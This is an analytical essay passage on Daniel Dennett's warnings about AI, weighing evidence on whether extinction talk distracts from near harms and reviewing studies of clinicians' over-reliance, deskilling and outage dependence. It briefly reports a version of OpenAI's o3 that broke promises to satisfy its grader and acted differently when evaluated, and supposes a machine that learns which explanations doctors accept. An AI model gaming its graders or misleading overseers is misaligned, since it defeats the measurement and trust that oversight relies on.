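| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

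Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the results that would look significant by chance. Only three of these effects remained clear after the correction: the two increases for existential harm and the increase of 0.18 for immediate harm. In Study 1, frightening people about extinction also made them think AI more capable of everyday harm. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction, and the larger third study found a small change in the opposite direction. In that study, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

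This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about nearer harms. But the main results are ratings, and a participant can give every danger a ten, whereas an hour or a dollar spent on one problem can't also go to another. The immediate harms in the experiments were also the usual ones, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Dennett feared that people would trust machines too much and become helpless without them, which is harder to put in a headline.

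An experiment on individuals also can't show which stories editors would have run, which projects foundations would have funded, or which bills legislatures would have debated if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens in institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have created a "visibility gap" around documented harms. By contrast, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

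### What the newspapers covered

In May 2023 Dennett published an essay in The Atlantic warning about AI systems that pass as human. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's, wrote in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) that neither this essay nor a similar one by the historian Yuval Noah Harari had really reshaped public discussion. He thought this was because they had to compete with the idea that AI would cause human extinction, which he considered more far-fetched but also scarier and much better funded.

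The explanation fits Dennett's own view of the singularity as a successful meme. But Schliesser offered it in passing, without data, and he had commented on a draft of the essay. Besides, few magazine essays reshape public discussion even when they have no rivals.

Two studies of news coverage allow a rough check of this argument. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of articles, legal risks and threats to rights in 32.9 percent, and existential risks in 7.2 percent. "Cognitive" risks, which combined over-reliance on AI with emotional harm and the loss of human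 creativity, appeared in 14.2 percent.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers used different categories to classify 12,385 articles from six countries. One category, which covered over-reliance, unsafe use and the loss of human agency, closely matched Dennett's worry. It ranked last of the seven, at 9.3 percent.

So Dennett was right that newspapers neglected over-reliance, the danger that worried him, but extinction was not the main subject they covered instead. If editors had replaced every article on existential risk in the larger sample with one on over-reliance, the share for cognitive risks would have risen from 14.2 percent to at most 21.4 percent, still less than half the share for societal risks. Over-reliance lost far more space to jobs, deepfakes and privacy, which are also near dangers. The language model made many sorting errors in the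 larger study, both samples left out articles behind paywalls, and a front-page story counted the same as a brief item. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for extinction to have been the dominant subject.

Warnings of extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on such warnings have not produced sustained mobilization. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the story to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health, which they tested on 1,063 respondents, raise concern more. Dennett thought the idea of the singularity spread because people enjoy being frightened by it. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, that fright may help the idea spread without leading many people to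 act.

### Companies, funders and legislatures

A fuller version of the distraction argument describes how talk of extinction might change what institutions do. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* from articles by critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher David Thorstad. On this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Together these effects draw effort away from addressing the harms of existing AI.

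Swoboda and colleagues found little support for these claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear does. Executives are powerful in most industries, and tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the risks of their products. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 over inaccurate and biased pictures, which one would not expect from a company trying to keep attention on the far future. The same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

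One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so a skeptic may want to check the reasoning closely. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. The main weakness of their argument is that this evidence doesn't show whether nearer dangers got less attention than they would have had otherwise, which is what distraction means. If coverage of those dangers doubled from 100 articles to 200, but the AI boom alone would have raised it to 250, then distraction reduced coverage by 50 articles.

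Grant figures have the same limitation, but they rule out a collapse in funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

Lawmakers have become more willing to legislate on catastrophic risk since Newsom's veto. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models in 2025, and that Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that will also require independent audits from 2028. It also reports almost 100 bills on chatbots in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law.

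Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, highlights only one law on the most advanced models, the Illinois law. Most of the other highlighted laws concern nearer dangers, some of them close to the ones Dennett worried about. Several states restricted the use of AI in deciding whether health insurance will pay for a treatment, required a licensed professional to review such decisions, or banned AI therapy chatbots. At least one state affirmed that public school teachers must be human. These laws limit the authority that people may hand to machines, and legislatures passed them in the same year that talk of catastrophe also led to laws.

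Opposition to regulating AI at all seems to have been a greater obstacle to such laws than fear of superintelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) describes a moratorium on state AI laws that Republican senators proposed in 2025 and the Senate rejected. That December, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome". According to the article, federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI regulation without dramatically reducing the number of laws.

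### Likelier, more urgent or worse

The premise that nearer dangers are more likely or more urgent leaves out how bad each danger would be. The philosopher Huw Price focused on severity in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), his reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He stated the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

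Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he took that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could end the human species. On this view, people who raise the alarm have to show only that the chance isn't negligible, while people who want to dismiss it have to be almost certain they're right.

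An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention for any fantasy by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replied that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent if AI reached human-level intelligence.

Price's rule works better against Nature than against Dennett, because Dennett's nearer danger, the collapse of society, was also enormous. Both dangers Dennett compared meet Price's low threshold, so ranking them requires knowing how likely each is and how much people can do about it.

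A danger can be likely but distant enough to leave for later. Some skeptics think superintelligence is such a danger because people would first have to build the machine, give it resources, automate the whole economy and perhaps give it access to weapons, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that having so many chances to stop makes the danger less urgent.

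This argument fit poorly with Dennett's own views. He described a staircase that people climb by accepting one irresistible offer at a time, and they may pass the checkpoints without treating any of them as a decision. Such a danger needs attention early, while refusing is still easy, as Dennett said of dependence on machines.

The distraction argument depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to threaten human existence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about this threat make it relatively more attractive to work on other problems. These include poverty, global health and climate change as well as the immediate harms of AI, so the attention people withdraw from superintelligence might not go to the dangers of clueless machines.

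*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) rests the argument on a forecast. It contends that after 60 years there was no sign of machines that improve themselves or strategically work against their makers, and that researchers should therefore lower their estimate of the danger and attend to job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. The reasoning is sound, since the absence of an expected sign is evidence. But new signs should then raise the estimate, and within a year researchers had one in the version of OpenAI's o3 that broke promises to satisfy its grader.

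The distraction argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share Dennett's view of how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within ten years will think Dennett is distracting people from it, while someone who thinks it is a thousand years away already has little reason to worry about it.

### Whether work on one danger helps with the other

The premise that work on superintelligence does little to address nearer dangers was fairly plausible in 2012. Essays on whether an uploaded mind would still be the same person would not help a hospital cope with a network failure. Since then, much of the work on superintelligence has shifted to experiments on existing systems, and it now overlaps more with work on nearer dangers.

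*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compares AI safety, which focuses mainly on the risk of losing control of advanced systems, with AI ethics, which concentrates on present injustices. It finds that the two fields sometimes study the same problem under different names. Safety researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, which they call interpretability, while ethicists ask for transparency. Safety researchers also study "scalable oversight", or how people can reliably supervise systems too complex to check in the ordinary way, while ethicists demand accountability.

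Scalable oversight is directly relevant to Dennett's example of the doctor who dares not overrule a diagnostic machine. She needs a way to tell when a system that usually outperforms her is wrong. People would face a much harder version of the same problem with a superintelligence. A method that worked for superintelligence would probably help the doctor too, and her hospital is a good place to test whether simpler methods work.

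The overlap is only partial. Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, though they doubt the amount is significant. In their example, some accounts of current risk might give priority to removing biased and toxic material from training data, while some accounts of existential risk might imply that this is ineffective. If a developer can fund only one safety measure, the two aims compete. The evidence about headlines and laws doesn't refute this modest version of the distraction argument, but it is a better reason to argue over particular budgets than to tell people to stop thinking about superintelligence.

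One could also argue that work on nearer dangers will take care of the far one. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI threatens human existence only in combination with human weaknesses such as greed, carelessness and misplaced trust. People have good reasons to guard against those weaknesses anyway, and doing so would also prevent the catastrophe, so there is little need to study machine takeovers separately. This is close to Dennett's view in 2019 that the machines were helpless by themselves.

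Swoboda and colleagues find two problems with the argument. First, if a defender traces every disaster back to somebody's mistake, the claim that human frailty is always involved is true but gives no guidance. Second, working out which mistakes matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen. Requiring a doctor to confirm every diagnosis guards against misplaced trust in an honest machine, but it might fail against a machine that had learned which explanations doctors accept. Nobody would think to test for that without considering machines with goals of their own.

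### Harms too slow to notice

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on dangers competing for attention. It describes "trajectory neglect", the tendency to underestimate harms that build up over a long history of use. This happens when safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. The paper argues that being harder to see is no reason to take slow harms less seriously, but it doesn't claim that they are worse than existential ones.

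This suits Dennett's staircase better than his own talk of distraction did. Suppose that assessors test a diagnostic program on 1,000 cases and find nothing wrong with its answers. That wouldn't establish that hospitals could safely use it for years, because doctors who rely on it every day might stop forming their own opinions, and that harm wouldn't appear in the answers. Researchers who moved from superintelligence to diagnostic programs would miss it too if they used the same kind of test. To detect it, they would have to follow the doctors over time.

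The paper also warns against counting every change in a user as damage. Some studies of AI companions, for example, have found that people feel less lonely for a while after using them. An assessment has to name a bad outcome and check whether using AI leads to it. Dennett named one in 2015, when he wrote that people might become helpless if their machines ever shut down. Researchers can test for that by letting doctors use a diagnostic program for some months, taking it away, and comparing their diagnoses with the ones they made before they had it.

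## The nearer dangers: misplaced authority, lost skills and fragile dependence

Dennett expected that if people kept handing tasks to machines, they would give the machines too much authority, lose the skills they stopped using, and be helpless after a shutdown. All three dangers come from people giving up control through a series of choices that each make sense.

### How sensible steps could add up to a loss

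In 2015 Dennett described a staircase of growing reliance on machines. Near the bottom, people stop memorizing train timetables because their phones can show them. Much higher up, doctors rely on diagnostic programs. He imagined that law and even science done by hand might one day survive only in a niche, next to "artisanal pottery and hand-knitted sweaters". At every step people choose between reliable results and the human touch, and he thought they would keep choosing the results.

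He didn't explain in detail how steps that each do some good could add up to harm. This can happen when a later step weakens a safeguard that made the earlier ones safe. Suppose a diagnostic program makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and the doctor who checks its work catches 9 of them, so one gets through. Its makers then cut the mistakes to 5 in 1,000. The doctor sees fewer mistakes, checks less carefully and catches only half, so two or three get through. Patients are worse off, although the program has improved and the doctor had an understandable reason to relax.

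An organization may also let skills disappear because the harm falls on others. A hospital that lets a program read its routine scans saves money this year. But junior radiologists learn on routine scans, so in ten years other hospitals may struggle to find senior radiologists who can tell when a program is wrong. No single hospital can prevent this by keeping its own routine scans for junior radiologists.

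These examples show only that the process is possible. Whether it happens depends on how people treat a machine's advice, how fast their skills fade and what they do when the machine stops working. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, Dennett's main example.

### Watson and the sepsis alarm

Dennett thought diagnosis might be the best use of the technology behind IBM's Watson. He wrote that if Watson proved better than human experts, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results.

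Watson did not turn out that way. IBM sold hospitals in several countries a version that recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. Its trainers had used a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real records. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already shelved a separate Watson project after spending more than $62 million on it. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

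The episode fits Dennett's warning, since hospitals paid for a system's advice before anyone had shown that the advice was good. The mistake is easy to make, and Dennett came close to making it himself when he wrote in 2015 that doctors were becoming dependent on systems "provably more reliable than any human diagnostician". That may have been true of a few narrow tasks, but no system of the time could match good doctors at diagnosis in general.

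The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), is a better-documented case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. At those rates, if 66 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would catch 22, miss 44 and raise about 160 false alarms.

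Doctors had used the model routinely without anyone realizing how badly it performed. They see one alert at a time, and can learn little about the model's error rate from a single false alarm. This is the clearest case so far of what Dennett feared, although the model only raised alarms and doctors still decided on treatment.

### Doctors who follow bad advice

Dennett also thought people would trust machines too much because they always overestimate how much machines understand. His example was Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program, which impressed its users with very simple tricks. He therefore expected people to ask machines to do more than they were designed to do, and to believe the results when they shouldn't.

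Experiments confirm that doctors follow bad advice from machines. In one that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right but 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Real screening systems are wrong much less often, and no patient's health depended on these ratings, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

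A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would correct a machine when they could see evidence against it. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw the result after every decision.

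They gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients with the favorable label and to 56 percent of the others. When they were asked afterward to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, their ratings averaged 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both.

Part of the explanation may be that the labels influenced who got the drug, which made them look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48 percent of the rest, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who looked only at recoveries in each group would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other.

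A second experiment, with 118 physicians, ruled out this excuse. The drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the favored group and 37 percent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that physicians who know nothing about a disease have some reason to accept a classification. In a real clinic, they would also have the patient's history. But the results raise doubts about Dennett's explanation. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than the others did. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to an AI for some and to a human expert for others. The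 advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. So doctors may follow a machine because they tend to follow advice when unsure, without crediting the machine with any special understanding.

If that is right, teaching people how little machines understand will help less than Dennett hoped. Some evidence for this comes from a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in half of the cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The course therefore did not remove the effect of the errors, but the trial can't show whether it reduced that effect, because no untrained physicians took part.

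People do not always defer to AI, either. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations but also rejected about one in six of the correct ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. The doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments.

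### When the machine is the better diagnostician

People can also give a machine too little authority. In another trial from Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with access and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

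The gap between doctors and machines looks larger in a Microsoft study that Science published in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents discuss a case as a panel of specialists might. It started with only the patient's complaint and had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1 percent. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80.3 percent of the time and the physicians 46.8 percent. The system's tests would have cost about a third to a half as much as the physicians'.

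The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. As UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out, the study compared the system with generalists working alone, but specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The patients were also simulated. The emergency cases are more relevant to generalists, and the system still led on them by more than 30 points. The gap was smaller in a different study of emergency diagnosis, described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), where an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians.

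Most of the diagnostic ability in Microsoft's study came from a general-purpose language model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone solved 78.9 percent of the hard cases, at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case. Microsoft's panel added only about four percentage points, though it lowered that cost by around $3,000, and it made almost no difference in the emergency cases. Watson had required years of work specifically on medicine. Now a model that anyone can use provides most of what a company needs for a diagnostic system, so doctors and patients don't have to wait for a hospital to buy one.

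Microsoft and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions about real patients. Until they do, nobody knows how much of its advantage would remain in a clinic, where patients leave things out and tests go wrong. But the simulated results are strong enough that it is now worth finding out whether Dennett's "if" about Watson holds for its successors.

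### Authority that matches measured competence

Dennett's essay argues that doctors must defer to a machine that diagnoses better than they do, yet it ends by warning people not to give machines authority. The two claims are consistent if a machine's authority should match its competence and somebody has measured that competence. His closing sentence objects only to authority "far beyond their competence". In Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate, he said much the same thing, that people can give machines "more autonomy than they can handle".

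On this reading, the word "clueless" adds very little. Dennett wrote that whether Watson could think was beside the point. A machine with no understanding but an excellent record on thousands of real patients deserves more authority over a diagnosis than an untested machine that can think. Understanding matters indirectly, because a system that adapts to new circumstances is more likely to stay competent outside test conditions.

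A hospital needs to measure how well doctors and the machine do together. In the GPT-4 trial, the model's score of 92 percent was almost no guide to how physicians would do with its help. Breast screening has better evidence. A Swedish trial that Sánchez describes randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign of what readers had missed, were no more common. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. Still, a clinic that hands over some of this work has good evidence that women will not be worse off, evidence that the buyers of the sepsis model lacked.

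Measurements can also show when a doctor should overrule the machine. In 100 cases like the hardest ones in Microsoft's study, the machine would get 83 right and the doctor 36. If she overruled it in 20 cases picked at random, the expected number of correct diagnoses would fall to about 74. But if she overruled it in only 10 cases, of a kind where she gets 6 right and it gets 3, the total would rise to 86. A doctor who is much worse than the machine overall can still improve the result if she can recognize the cases where it is weak. If she can't, Dennett's duty to defer applies, and her supervision makes the results worse.

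The law has not settled who should bear the blame. Dennett predicted that a doctor who overruled a better machine would invite a malpractice suit. According to Sánchez, using AI is not yet the customary standard of care, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. England's National Health Service has received its first negligence claims that name the use of AI as a possible factor, and the regulator of British doctors has received referrals about doctors who misused it. These cases concern how doctors used AI, and there is no sign yet of the wave of suits that Dennett expected against doctors who overrule it.

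Matching a machine's authority to its measured competence is a sound rule if the machine behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The rule is less safe for a model like the late version of o3, which kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed its grader wanted. A hospital could measure such a model's competence accurately and still wrongly predict what it would do the next day.

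### Skills that fade and skills nobody learns

Dennett applied the rule "use it or lose it" to people who let machines think for them. In 2019 he asked the Brooklyn audience who knew a procedure for extracting a square root. He had learned one in about eighth grade, but people now use a calculator. He expected many more important talents to disappear except among "cranky craftsmen", who would still know how to read a map or make a horseshoe.

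Almost nobody is worse off for having forgotten how to work out a square root by hand, because calculators are cheap, almost perfectly reliable and easy to replace. Losing a skill is dangerous only where people would need it to take over if the machine failed, or to notice that it had failed, and in medicine they need it for both.

The best-known evidence of lost skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez summarizes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that had introduced such a system. They compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent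 of the later ones. If AI caused the fall, a few months of using it reduced these doctors' detection rate by about a fifth.

The study can't establish that it did. Nobody assigned patients at random, and once a center has AI, the patients doctors examine without it may differ from those they examined before. The season or some other change at the centers might also have affected the results. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could account only for factors the researchers had recorded.

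*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test in Norway. Thirteen doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

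| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but afterward neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between doctors.

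This is better evidence than the Polish study, because it followed the same doctors through all three phases and was designed to answer the question. But it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically consistent with anything from a small gain to a fall of roughly five percentage points, and the Polish fall was six. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things, adenomas in Poland and larger polyps of any kind in Norway. Together they don't settle whether experienced doctors lose this skill.

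The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomized trial with about 1,000 high school math students. Students who could use a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, but then did 17 percent worse on an exam they took without the tutor.

Shen and Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomized trial at Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly early-career programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterward, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent, and the group with AI had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The trial was small, and because it covered a single session, it can't show whether the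 programmers with AI would have caught up after a few weeks on the job.

A study of logic puzzles suggests that learners may not notice the problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants worked alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker participants may have been more likely to ask, which could explain some of the difference. But participants' scores with AI consistently overstated how well they did without it, so a student or an employer who judged by those scores would think the learning had gone well.

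Much depends on whether the person or the AI does the practicing. The review of skill formation also describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practiced empathic communication themselves and the AI only evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about five-sixths of the original group. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, draws the same distinction for competitive programmers. He followed 10,419 users of a practice website with no enforced limits on AI, and linked their records to the rosters of two major contests that ban it and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that programmers who had used AI to add to their practice got through the qualifying rounds, while those who had used it to replace practice did not. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that better programmers choose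 better ways to practice.

So Dennett's slogan describes the less certain part of the danger. Adults who already have a skill may keep it for a long time, but people who let a machine do their exercises often never acquire it. The loss would then appear slowly, as experienced doctors and programmers retired and their successors had weaker skills of their own. Maden notes that Dennett's argument raises this question about medical schools, which might drop large parts of their courses because machines do the work better.

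### A lifeboat drill for the Internet

Dennett's fear of a sudden shutdown had less to do with AI. *Living Without The Internet For A Couple Of Weeks* (Dennett, 2013), his answer to Edge's 2013 question about what people should worry about, was about dependence on the Internet. In the early 1980s he had worried that computers would widen the gap between rich and poor. He was starting to look for remedies when the Internet spread information more widely than he had thought possible. But its success also left everyone vulnerable. Dennett wrote that a poor teenager could not build a nuclear weapon but could use a laptop to spend hours every day looking for the network's weak spots, at almost no cost or risk.

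Dennett feared the panic a long Internet blackout would cause more than the blackout itself. He suggested nationwide drills, like the lifeboat drill that cruise ship passengers must do on their first day at sea. The drills would show whether hospitals, fire stations, supermarkets and pharmacies could keep working, and how people would get information they could trust. He admitted that he had little confidence in his guesses and ended by asking whether there were any experts on the subject.

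Real outages have since tested how well people cope when computer systems fail. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

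Several technology outages occurred within a week in November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that they hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and that a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. AI did play an indirect part in at least one outage. Organizations have been rushing to fix security flaws that AI discovered, and hasty fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such fixes for the National Security Agency's outage.

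None of these failures caused the panic Dennett predicted, so his claim that a crash could destroy society within days looks exaggerated. But they are only a partial test, because phones, payments and news kept working for most people, and he had in mind a blackout of large parts of the Internet that lasted for weeks.

Dennett had also expected a different kind of failure, in which an attacker defeated a well-designed, decentralized network. In 2024 the network was fine, and the weak point was a single product that thousands of organizations had each bought for good reasons. Diagnostic AI could create the same weakness. If 100 hospitals use independent programs that each fail on one day in 1,000, patients can go elsewhere when one fails. On any given day, the chance that two particular hospitals both fail is one in a million. If all 100 use the same model, they will all fail together about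 once every three years. Each hospital's risk is the same either way, so it has no reason of its own to choose a less popular program.

A hospital could hold a lifeboat drill for AI by switching off its diagnostic program for a day and recording how its doctors do. Sánchez similarly proposes regular audits of how competent doctors are without assistance, though nobody has yet shown that such audits make patients safer. The audits would measure both dependence and lost skills, and the hospital would learn whether its doctors can still check the program.

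### When every step goes well

The dangers Dennett described arise when machines make mistakes that nobody catches, or stop working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that handing over tasks step by step could end in catastrophe even if the machines work as intended. It describes how people might lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through present trends and incentives alone, without a hostile machine or any single breakthrough in AI.

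Employers have always needed workers, and states have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have had reasons to treat people tolerably well. Each time an organization replaces people with AI, it saves money or gains an advantage over its rivals, but has a little less reason to care what people want. By the time people object, they may have lost the income and bargaining power that would have made anyone listen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of this process that ends with people unable to pay for basic needs. It stresses that no single system or event is responsible, so most of the protection has to come from how society manages AI and supports people rather than from the design of any one machine.

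*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will progress without interruption while people steadily lose power. That is doubtful, because millions of people who had lost their jobs could still vote for some time, and could use their votes to slow the process. Mass unemployment would also leave companies with fewer customers to pay for the next round of AI. Such scenarios are most plausible if the losses come slowly, or if countries are afraid to stop while their rivals continue.

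Dennett and Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same gradual handover of decisions to machines, but they would disagree about what makes it safer. Better machines reduce the danger Dennett describes, since authority that exceeds a machine's competence today may not exceed it next year. But they increase the danger of disempowerment, because people hand over more to machines that do the work well. Even if every handover satisfied the rule that authority should match measured competence, people could still end up with no say in how their society works, because the rule applies to each decision separately and doesn't limit how many they give away.

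Another helpful condition is that people remain able to take back what they hand over. Dennett's proviso about keeping one's skills and his lifeboat drills are both part of this. But taking back control also depends on who has money, votes and the legal right to switch a system off, which he said little about in 2015.

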